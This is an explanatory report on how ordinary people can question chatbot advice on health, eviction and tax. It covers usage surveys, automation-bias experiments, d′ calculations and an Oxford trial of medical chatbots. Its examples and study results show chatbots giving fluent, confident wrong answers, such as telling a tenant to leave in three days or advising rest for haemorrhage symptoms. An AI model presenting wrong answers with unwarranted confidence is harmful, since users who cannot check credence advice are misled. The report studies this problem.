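# Can non-experts contest AI advice in law, tax and medicine?

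## What it means to contest expert advice without expertise

People now ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude questions they would once have taken to a doctor, lawyer or accountant, or kept to themselves. The chatbots usually answer within seconds, often for free. Insurers, tax authorities and other institutions also use AI when they make decisions about people. In both cases, a non-expert (someone without training in the field) has to work out what to do about an answer or decision that may be wrong.

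Three invented but ordinary cases show the difficulty.

A man gets a severe headache that reaches its worst within a minute. He tells a chatbot that he has a terrible headache and has slept badly, but doesn't mention how fast the pain peaked. The chatbot replies that he probably has a tension headache or a migraine and should take a painkiller and rest. The reply includes no question about how fast the pain peaked. A headache that peaks within a minute can come from bleeding around the brain, which needs emergency care.

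A tenant in California finds a notice on her door giving her three days to pay overdue rent or leave. According to the chatbot she consults, she must be out by the third day. In fact, the notice only lets the landlord start a court case after three days, not counting weekends and court holidays. She can defend the case, and only an officer acting on a court order can remove her.

An employee in the United States works from home two days a week and asks a chatbot whether she can deduct part of her rent from her taxable income. The chatbot answers that she can, for a room that she uses regularly and only for work. That is roughly the rule for self-employed people, but an employee can't take the deduction on a federal return.

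Current chatbots often answer questions like these correctly. But their wrong answers sound as fluent and confident as their right ones, and a person who asked because they didn't know the answer may not be able to tell them apart.

### How many people ask

The best figures are for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. In the survey, 34% of adults said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor, the same decision the man with the headache faces.

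The share depends on the wording. In February 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*, by another Pew team (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49% of US adults use chatbots and 20% use them "to get medical advice". Some of the gap between 20% and 34% may be growth over four months, but more of it is probably because people who ask about a lab result don't think of that as medical advice. The health-policy organisation KFF asked how often people use AI for health information. In May, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults did so at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. In March, KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% had done so in the past year.

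The clearest recent figure for law comes from a British survey of 3,287 people, which the law-reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab ran between December 2025 and January 2026. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and that 233 of those (16.3%) had asked a chatbot about it. Seventy-seven of the 233 shared their conversations, whose topics included evictions, tenancy deposits, dismissals and faulty goods. The researchers recruited through Prolific, an online panel, so the survey misses people who are rarely online, and the share in the whole population is probably somewhat lower.

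Surveys disagree on how many Americans use AI for their taxes. In February 2026, Qlik's *Mid-Career Americans Emerge as AI-Power Users During the 2026 Tax Season* reported that 11% of Americans required to file had used AI for tax help or planned to. Quartz reports another company's survey in which 21% said they would use AI to help do their taxes. Adobe's *The new tax assistant* gives a figure of 26% for surveyed US workers, up from 11% a year before. The surveys asked different questions of different groups, and all three come from companies that use surveys partly as publicity. Together they support at most a rough estimate of between a tenth and a quarter.

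The growth in the use of AI for tax questions is less doubtful. According to Government Technology, OpenAI counted four times as many tax queries on ChatGPT in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Flanagan's *4 ways AI can help with your tax return* cites a 2026 Starling Bank survey in which one in five British sole traders used AI for tax and accounting.

### What counts as contesting

Contesting advice or a decision means questioning it on grounds relevant to whether it is right, with some chance of changing the outcome.

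If the tenant stays because she has nowhere else to go, she has done the right thing but hasn't contested the advice, because her reason has no bearing on whether it was correct. The same is true of someone who rejects advice because they distrust computers on principle. Relevant grounds include a fact the chatbot lacked, a statute that contradicts its answer, or an arithmetic error. The challenge must also be able to change the outcome, which excludes complaints that can have no effect. If the outcome is the person's own next step, changing their mind for a good reason is enough, but if an institution has acted, someone else has to agree to change the decision.

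A person who wants to contest an answer can take up to six steps:

1. Supply the facts. The man has to mention how fast the headache came on, though he has no particular reason to think that the speed matters.
2. Judge the answer by reading it. The employee might notice that nothing in it depends on whether she has an employer.
3. Check it against something outside the conversation, such as a court's self-help pages or the tax authority's guidance on home offices.
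4. Get a second opinion, from another AI or from a professional.
5. Hear the opposing case. The tenant could ask for the best argument that she may stay and set it beside the argument that she must go. AI researchers have a formal version of this, called debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a less expert judge picks one.
6. Use a legal right, such as an appeal, where one exists.

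Hardly anyone will take all six for one question, and the order can vary, but mistakes carry forward. If the man rings a nurse and again leaves out how suddenly the pain began, the second opinion may be as wrong as the first and will make him more confident.

Many people already do some of this. Only 6% of the chatbot users in the JUSTICE survey had relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else with a dispute, although they were less likely to have gone to a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%). Some used the chatbot to contest a human expert. One had learned that their solicitor checked a building's height on Google Maps, and wanted to know whether that was acceptable.

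### Credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that a buyer can judge before paying, such as the colour of a coat, from qualities that appear only in use, such as the taste of tinned soup. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), by Michael Darby and Edi Karni, added credence qualities, which the buyer can't judge even after use and has to take on trust. One of its examples is the removal of an appendix. The patient recovers the same way whether the organ was diseased or healthy, and so never learns whether the operation was necessary.

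A credence good is a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Medical, legal and tax advice are all credence goods. If a patient's headache fades by evening, he can't tell whether the chatbot recognised a migraine or he was lucky. A tenant who loses in court can't easily tell whether the advice was bad or the case was weak.

Darby and Karni were writing about fraud. An expert who both diagnoses a problem and sells the cure has a reason to recommend too much of it, and the customer can't tell. A chatbot has no operation to sell, so most of that motive is absent. This is an advantage over some human experts, but it doesn't help the customer spot an honest mistake. Some of the protections developed for human experts, such as licensing and liability for negligence, also fit chatbots poorly. Government Technology noted that OpenAI published its tax figures with a reminder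 that ChatGPT "is not intended to replace professional advice".

Satisfaction is weak evidence of a credence good's quality. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of people who use chatbots for health call the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% unhelpful. But people may find an answer helpful because it is clear, quick and reassuring, whether or not it is correct.

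People's confidence in judging AI advice may not reflect their ability to do it. KFF found that 56% of US adults feel confident that they can tell true from false health information from AI. The share is 69% among those who use AI for health at least monthly and 51% among the rest. Practice may teach people to spot errors, but it is just as possible that confident people use AI more, or that people grow confident because they never find out about the errors they miss.

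### How medicine, law and tax differ

A single service can have several of the kinds of qualities that Darby and Karni described. Someone may be able to look up part of what a chatbot tells them easily but have to take the rest on trust.

Non-experts can look up more in tax than in law or medicine. The tax authority publishes its rules, rates and thresholds, and the employee could find the rule on home offices in a few minutes if she knew to search for her employment status. Law comes next, because statutes, court forms and deadlines are public, but how a judge will apply them to a particular lease often isn't written down anywhere. In medicine, the general warning about sudden headaches is easy to find, but the man can't learn from a website whether he is bleeding, because that takes an examination and usually a scan.

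Some errors also take much longer to notice than others. A missed bleed may show within hours, while a missed cancer can take years to show. Many wrong answers are never noticed because the patient gets better anyway. Legal errors tend to show up at a deadline or a hearing. In California, a tenant has ten court days to answer an eviction case, so a tenant who does nothing may learn of her mistake from a judgment against her.

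Tax errors can go unnoticed for a long time, since the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, generally has three years from filing to demand more tax. *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* (Shibu, 2026) describes someone whom a chatbot wrongly told that crypto income under $3,000 need not be reported on a return. The IRS disagreed, and the filer is now a client of a professional who helps people in trouble with the agency. A missed deduction is even harder to notice, because if a chatbot fails to mention one that the filer could have claimed, usually nobody else will tell them.

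In all three fields, the loss from bad AI advice falls mainly on the person who asked for it. According to Quartz, tax filers answer to the IRS for whatever is in their returns, and those who underpay will probably owe interest and penalties on top of the tax. "The alibi can't be that ChatGPT told me to do it", the financial adviser Patrick Runyen says in the article. Someone harmed by a negligent doctor, lawyer or accountant can at least try to recover the loss from that professional or their insurer.

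The most important difference is probably whether the damage can be undone. The employee can amend her return and pay what she owes. The tenant can ask a court to set aside a judgment if she acts quickly and has a good reason for missing the deadline, but she is unlikely to get the flat back if she has already handed over the keys. Some of the harm from a brain haemorrhage is permanent.

### Advice and decisions

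Suppose the man does go to hospital. A scan finds nothing wrong, and his health insurer, which screens claims with AI, refuses to pay, saying the scan was unnecessary.

The chatbot's answer was advice that he had asked for and could ignore, and it had no effect until he acted on it. The insurer's refusal is a decision, and the bill stands whether or not he agrees with the reasoning. Most legal rights to an explanation, an appeal or reconsideration by a human apply only to decisions. He can therefore appeal the refusal, but his protection against a bad answer about his headache depends almost entirely on the earlier steps.

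Advice can also lead to a decision. If the employee deducts her home office and the IRS disallows the deduction, she can appeal that decision. But an appeal is for showing that the IRS got the rule wrong, which it didn't, and it doesn't address the bad advice she received.

### When contesting is meaningful

Anyone can type "are you sure?" into a chatbot, so contesting its advice is nearly always possible. But contesting isn't worth much unless the person objects more often when the advice is wrong than when it is right, and can spare the time, effort and money it takes. The objection also has to be able to change something.

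The first condition requires more than scepticism, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a person gets 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. If she rejects every second answer regardless of its content, she will on average reject 10 wrong answers and 40 right ones. One in five of her objections is justified, the same rate as if she had picked answers at random. A second person rejects 15 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones. This person objects less than half as often, and about two thirds of the objections are justified. The ability to tell wrong advice from right advice is called sensitivity. It differs from general wariness and from resistance to automation bias, which is the tendency to follow automated output and neglect contrary evidence.

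People can see that something is wrong and still lack sensitivity. Shibu recounts how Zhiyao Pei, a consultant, asked three chatbots how California's franchise tax would affect Pei's business. They gave conflicting answers, and Gemini dismissed another chatbot's work as a "hallucination", meaning invented content presented as fact. Pei paid the highest of the amounts. That may well have been prudent, but Pei did not find out which answer was correct and may have overpaid.

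A check is worth making when the chance that the answer is wrong, multiplied by the loss the check would prevent, is greater than the cost of the check. In the home office example, suppose the deduction would save the employee $400 in tax. If she claims it wrongly and the IRS notices, she has to pay the $400 she already owed, so her loss is only the interest and perhaps a 20% penalty, or about $100 in total. If the chance of a wrong answer is one in five, checking is worth about $20 to her, which justifies ten minutes on the IRS website but not an appointment with an accountant.

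For the headache, the possible loss is so large that even a one-in-a-hundred chance of a bleed is a good reason to go to hospital, though most people who go will turn out to have been fine. People also differ in what they can bear. KFF found that 19% of people who use AI for health information gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. For them, the most reliable check is to see a provider, which is the expense they were trying to avoid.

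The last condition depends partly on timing. The tenant who reads the court's website on the second day can stay and prepare a defence, but if she reads it a week after moving out, discovering her mistake will do her little good. When someone contests a decision, it also depends on who hears the objection. The man can send his insurer a careful letter from his doctor explaining why the scan was necessary, but it will help only if the person who opens it is allowed to reverse the refusal.

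## How often people follow wrong AI advice, and how to measure it

Researchers studied how people rely on automated systems long before chatbots existed, first in aviation and later in medicine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) traces the term automation bias to the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who divided it into two kinds of error.

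A commission error is following wrong advice. The tenant makes one if she moves out on the third day because the chatbot told her to. An omission error is missing something because the system didn't flag it. The man with the headache makes one if he never considers how fast the pain came on, because the chatbot didn't ask. Omission errors are probably harder for a non-expert to contest, since the answer may contain no false statement to look up.

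The effects of wrong AI advice can also be large, even among experts. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The AI failed to mark 14 of the cancers, and the median share of these that readers found fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that they also examined these images slightly less actively with the AI.

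The AI's false alarms did not make readers less accurate. On 14 cases in which the AI had marked something harmless, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. The test set contained far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see, and with ten readers the sizes of these effects are uncertain. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the work as a pilot study and reports that the researchers urged caution in interpreting it.

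The causes of automation bias are less settled than its existence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reviews several possible causes, including inexperience with the task, mental load, trusting the system more than oneself, and the effort of checking its output. Another is anchoring, in which the first piece of information a person sees influences their later judgement. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Some experiments have found that people rely on automation more when rushed, and others that they rely on it less. In the paper's own experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgements for wrong AI estimates more often, but when they did, their errors were bigger.

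For non-experts, the effort of verifying probably matters most of these. An accountant can check the home-office answer from memory, but the employee has to find the rule and work out whether it covers her.

### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) use these definitions and argue that researchers should measure both failures instead of asking people how much they trust an AI. Someone can trust a system a great deal and still catch its mistakes, or distrust it and follow it anyway because they have nothing better.

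*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for all four outcomes from an experiment on used cars. The participants were 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars but didn't work in the trade. Each judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. The listings included photographs and technical details, and each was shown with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Three car experts had independently determined the right answers, and the researchers selected the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time.

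Participants saw one of four interfaces, 60 people to each. The plainest showed only the AI's overall verdict. The most detailed also showed what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical data alone, with a short explanation of every verdict. Converted from percentages to counts, the 960 judgements that people made with the plain interface came out like this:

| | AI advice right (720) | AI advice wrong (240) |
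|---|---|---|
| Person accepted it | 488 | 135 (over-reliance) |
| Person rejected it | 232 (under-reliance) | 105 |

People accepted 56% of the wrong advice, which is the figure a researcher studying automation bias would emphasise. But they also rejected correct advice 232 times, more than twice as many times as they rejected wrong advice. Their final answers were correct in 61.8% of cases, compared with 75% if they had accepted all the advice.

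These rates won't carry over exactly to legal or medical advice. Most adults know more about used cars than about eviction procedure, so the AI's errors about cars should be easier to spot. But participants received the same fee however well they did, and someone about to lose a flat would presumably check the advice more carefully.

### Measuring how well people object

The share of wrong advice that a person rejects is a poor measure on its own, because anyone can raise it to 100% by rejecting everything. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with telling a signal from noise, offers a way round this. It separates how well a person distinguishes two things from how readily they say yes. Applied to advice, the first of these is sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"):

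d′ = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of right advice rejected)

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. In the previous section's example, the person who rejected every other answer has a d′ of 0, and the person who rejected 15 of 20 wrong answers and 8 of 80 right ones has a d′ of about 2.

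The used-car figures give much lower values:

| Interface | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 43.8% | 32.2% | −0.156 − (−0.462) | 0.31 |
| Detailed | 35.4% | 22.6% | −0.375 − (−0.752) | 0.38 |

The difference of 0.07 between the two interfaces is about half its standard error, so it may well be chance. The rejection rate changed far more, from 35% of all advice with the plain interface to 26% with the detailed one. People's final answers improved from 61.8% to 66.9% correct, but mainly because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. They also accepted more of its errors. Mishra and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different calculation. A company that tested only for accuracy would count the detailed interface as a success.

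The criterion measures how readily a person says yes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) calculates it as minus half the sum of the two z-values, so a higher number means the person needs more evidence before saying yes. For objections to the used-car advice, the criterion rises from 0.31 with the plain interface to 0.56 with the detailed one.

Benk and Miller's own experiment shows the same split in a different task. They gave 290 people puzzles of 16 words and asked whether each contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, while others saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Here d′ measures how well people spotted a theme, not bad advice. The recommendations had no significant effect on d′, but they lowered the criterion by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on the design, so people declared a theme present on weaker evidence. Overall accuracy hardly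 moved, and neither the participants nor anyone checking their scores would have noticed the change. Another group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation. Their criterion didn't differ significantly from that of people working alone, though they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, against 28.9 for those who saw a bare recommendation.

Neither measure fits numerical advice. For that, Rosbach and colleagues describe the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from their first estimate divided by the distance from that estimate to the advice. If the employee expects a refund of $600, a chatbot says $1,000 and she settles on $800, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way to the advice on average, and a study of family doctors assessing cancer risk with AI in which the average was 54%. A high weight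 is a problem only if the advice is worse than the person's own estimate.

### Harder and more varied questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people on a wider range of tasks than used-car pricing. Its questions came from nine sources, including long reading passages, factual searches, graduate-level science and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The over-reliance result comes from the 122 questions on which the AI, GPT-5-mini, had the lowest confidence. It answered only 46 of them correctly. The 46 participants, who had no expertise in the subjects, saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

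Taken at face value, those figures give a d′ of 0.46, in the same low range as the car buyers. But the 61% needs careful interpretation, because people who adopted a suggestion when the AI was wrong still answered correctly in 22% of cases, probably because the other suggestion was correct. The questions were also very hard. People working without the AI got only 19.3% of these items right, compared with 24.6% for those who saw the suggestions, so most of the people who followed a wrong suggestion would have been wrong anyway.

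In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, participants who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 28.9% of the time. In the used-car task, by contrast, rejecting "reasonable" automatically meant choosing "overpriced". Most legal, tax and medical questions are more like those of Xu and colleagues, because rejecting one answer doesn't reveal the right one. For example, the tenant may correctly doubt that she has to leave within three days but still not know how long she has.

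### What happens when the AI gets better

With the plain used-car interface, 105 of 337 objections were justified, or 31%. That share depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as on the person:

share justified = (e × w) / (e × w + (1 − e) × r)

Here e is the AI's error rate, w is the share of wrong advice that people reject, and r is the share of right advice that they reject. Suppose the AI improves until only 2% of its answers are wrong, but people still reject 43.8% of wrong advice and 32.2% of right advice. Out of 1,000 answers, 20 are wrong. People reject about 9 of those and about 316 of the 980 right ones, so just under 3% of their rejections are now justified.

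The person is still much better off with the improved AI, since accepting every answer would leave her with 20 wrong ones instead of 250. But she has less reason to take her own doubts seriously, and so does anyone else who has to deal with them. A professional or official who hears hundreds of mistaken objections for every few good ones may well stop listening carefully.

The calculation assumes that rejection rates stay fixed, which is unlikely to be quite true, because people rely on an AI more when they see fewer errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults each saw an AI make ten attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three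 and $0.21 after five.

But they adjusted only a little. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate people had seen, a chance to use it would be worth $0.45 after one failure and $0.25 after five. That is a difference of 20 cents, but the bids differed by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some caution was sensible. Bidding to use a tool also differs from accepting a particular answer. Still, Anthis and colleagues give good reason to expect people to object less to a better AI, and some reason to expect them to adjust too slowly. Outside the laboratory, people may adjust for the wrong reasons, because they see few of the errors in credence goods.

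Objecting less often doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a user of the plain interface learns that the AI is nearly always right and now rejects 5% of correct advice instead of 32%, while her d′ stays at 0.31. She will then reject only about 9% of wrong advice and accept the rest. If 2% of the AI's answers are wrong, between 3% and 4% of her objections will be justified, barely more than before.

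Research on people who search for rare targets suggests the same thing. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators missed a larger share of targets and raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. In one experiment, individual annotators missed more than half of the targets when these made up 10% of cases. Combining more people's answers didn't reduce those misses, because they all leaned towards answering that no target was present.

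At a 2% error rate, 20 of every 1,000 answers are wrong. For a user to catch half of those errors and have half of her objections justified, she could reject only 10 of the 980 right answers. That requires a d′ of about 2.3, more than seven times the car buyers' d′. Nobody in these experiments came close to that by reading an AI's answer and thinking about it.

It matters most that few objections are justified when people must act on their doubts without checking them first, as the car buyers did. The employee can look up the rule and still accept the advice.

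### Experts and laypeople

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is a clear test of whether professionals are also prone to following wrong AI advice. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust it, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

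| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that radiologists at three levels of experience were about equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones but still misjudged more than half of the mammograms. The study compared different mammograms, not the same ones with and without advice, so harder images could explain some of the fall in accuracy, though they seem unlikely to explain all 60 points of it.

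Software that helps weaker readers can hinder stronger ones. Roy and colleagues describe a study of computer-aided detection, the marking systems that preceded today's AI. The software raised the share of cancers found by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue, and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best.

Rosbach and colleagues report a much lower figure. Their pathologists judged each image alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. Wrong AI estimates overturned a correct first judgement at a rate of about 7%, and earlier studies in other medical fields found between 6% and 11%. This is compatible with Dratsch and colleagues' result because it counts only correct judgements that the AI overturned. A radiologist who would have misread the mammogram without AI still counts as a failure in the table above, but wouldn't count here.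 The narrower measure isolates the harm that the AI does, while the broader one is closer to what a patient cares about, which is whether the expert catches the AI's mistake.

Training helps people judge. In Benk and Miller's puzzles, people who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but AI recommendations lowered their criterion as much as everyone else's.

Doctors' reactions also vary with how well the AI has performed recently. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave doctors 30 cases to diagnose with AI advice. After each case, the doctors learned the correct diagnosis and then rated their trust in the AI. When they disagreed with the AI, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These two comparisons divide trust differently, so they can't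 give an exact d′, but combining them either way suggests about 0.9, which is much better than the car buyers. Some of the difference presumably comes from medical knowledge, and some must come from the AI's displayed confidence, a percentage that the researchers had made sure matched how often it was right.

### Whether explanations help

There is only weak evidence that people catch more wrong advice when an AI explains its reasons, even though explanations give them a chance to spot bad reasoning. Across all four used-car interfaces, explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Explanations made final answers somewhat more accurate, but Mishra and colleagues found no sign that people used them to tell good advice from bad.

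One drawback of showing people the separate verdicts from the photographs and the technical data was that they rejected wrong advice less often, 35.8% of the time instead of 41.9%. The drop came entirely from listings where the two verdicts agreed, for which the rejection rate fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. By design, the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no sign that the advice was right. Both verdicts also came from the same model. Seeing the verdicts conflict made no difference to what people did.

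Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations failed because they described how the AI had reached its verdict without adding new evidence about the car. If that is right, a home-office answer that names the rule and links to it will help the employee more than one that explains the deduction at length, because she can check the answer against the rule.

Among the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions meant to improve how people rely on AI, such as explanations, had a positive effect in seven, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six.

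Explanations that argue against the advice look more promising. In further experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason showed people reasons why the AI might be wrong when their trust was high, and reasons supporting it when their trust was low. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. A forced pause before answering also reduced over-reliance, but not under-reliance. Both methods depended on people reporting their trust after every question. The researchers could not infer trust accurately enough from behaviour alone. Chatbot users can apply part of this idea by asking for the strongest reasons that an answer might be wrong, although participants in the experiments were shown these reasons without asking.

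### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another common proposal is that people should form their own view before they see the AI's. The largest body of evidence comes from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. The participants were medical experts or laypeople. The AI was right 77% of the time.

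When people's own judgement differed from the AI's, they mostly kept their own. They rejected the AI's advice in 80% of cases where it was wrong and 66% of cases where it was right. That gives a d′ of 0.43, not much better than that of the car buyers, who saw the advice from the start. Having their own view seems to protect people from bad advice mainly by making them more likely to reject any advice.

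A comparison in the same data supports this reading. Berger and colleagues also had a second person, who hadn't seen the AI's answer, settle the disagreement. That person sided with the AI in 71% of cases where it was right, twice as often as people who had to give up their own answer, but rejected it in only 47% of cases where it was wrong. The second person had no earlier answer to defend, but was no better at telling right from wrong, with a d′ of 0.48, almost the same as for people judging against their own answer. Because the AI was right far more often than wrong, this arrangement raised the share of correct decisions by about 4.5 percentage points.

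So deciding before seeing the AI's advice is a good habit when the AI is often wrong or a mistake would do serious harm, but a poor one when the AI knows much more than the person. None of these studies establishes how large the effect is. That would require comparing people who decided first with people who saw the advice immediately, on the same questions and with everything else equal.

These results may also understate how often ordinary users follow wrong advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had several steps, and participants typically answered once before seeing the advice and again after it. Few people consult a chatbot that way. Before asking, the tenant could guess how long she has, and the employee could guess whether her rent is deductible. A surprising reply might then prompt them to check, but the man with the headache has no diagnosis of his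 own to compare with the chatbot's.

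## Giving the AI the facts: the Oxford medical trial

The chatbot's reply to the man with the headache is reasonable advice for most people who would type what he typed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 200 people who report a terrible headache and poor sleep is bleeding around the brain, but that this rises to 1 in 10 among those whose pain peaked within a minute. A tension headache or a migraine is by far the better guess if the chatbot isn't told how fast the pain peaked, but that detail means he should go to hospital at once.

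The reply is wrong only given a fact that he left out, so he can't find this kind of error by reading more carefully. Every sentence in the reply may be true, and if he looks up tension headaches, he will learn that they are common and that rest and painkillers help.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 1,298 UK adults could use a chatbot to work out what was wrong with a patient and where to seek help. A team at the University of Oxford led the trial. Participants took part between August and October 2024, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in February 2026.

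### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten cases, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, the kind of bleed the man might have. Each case described the patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history, and included details that didn't matter. In one case, a 20-year-old engineering student gets a severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. The doctors revised each case until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions each patient might plausibly have, and the researchers merged their lists.

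Participants played the patient in one or two cases. The researchers assigned them at random to one of four groups and collected 600 responses from each. Three groups used a chatbot, one with OpenAI's GPT-4o, one with Meta's Llama 3 and one with Cohere's Command R+. Command R+ searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the medical conditions that had led them to choose it.

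The course of action had to match the doctors' choice exactly, so choosing an ambulance unnecessarily counted as wrong, just like missing an emergency. The scoring of conditions was more lenient, because one match with the doctors' merged list was enough and wrong guesses did not lower the score.

### Where the right answer got lost

The researchers also gave each model the full text of the cases and asked it the same two questions, with no participant involved.

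| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in conversations with participants | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%.

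The control group named a relevant condition in a little under half of their answers, and their odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. About 43% of all participants' choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the case was. So the trial gives no sign that chatbots led people to the wrong choice more often than a web search did. But the chatbots didn't help with that choice either, and it matters more to a patient than the name of the condition.

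When given the whole case, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. A relevant condition came up in only about 69% of their conversations with participants, and participants included one in their final answers less than 35% of the time.

Missing facts explain at least part of the first drop. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and case, and found that in 16 the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of the 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked, but in the other nine they never did. One participant with the gallstones case didn't say where the pain was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the researchers asked the models directly to name conditions, while a participant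 might only have asked what to do.

The second drop was larger, and more facts wouldn't have prevented it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the chatbots' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants' own judgement added less than five percentage points. Relevant conditions came up most often in conversations with Command R+, but its users named the fewest on average, though that difference could be due to chance.

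A company that tests its chatbot without real users is likely to miss both problems. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with an AI playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their results on a given case also didn't predict people's results on it. Medical exam questions were no better a guide. On some topics a model scored above 80% on the exam questions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching case right.

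### Two messages about one headache

Two participants given the haemorrhage case used GPT-4o. One wrote that they had a terrible headache, that their neck was too stiff for them to look down and that light hurt their eyes. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or a tension headache and recommended a dark room and painkillers. The other wrote that they had suddenly developed the worst headache ever, and also mentioned the stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told this person to go to an emergency room because the symptoms could mean meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

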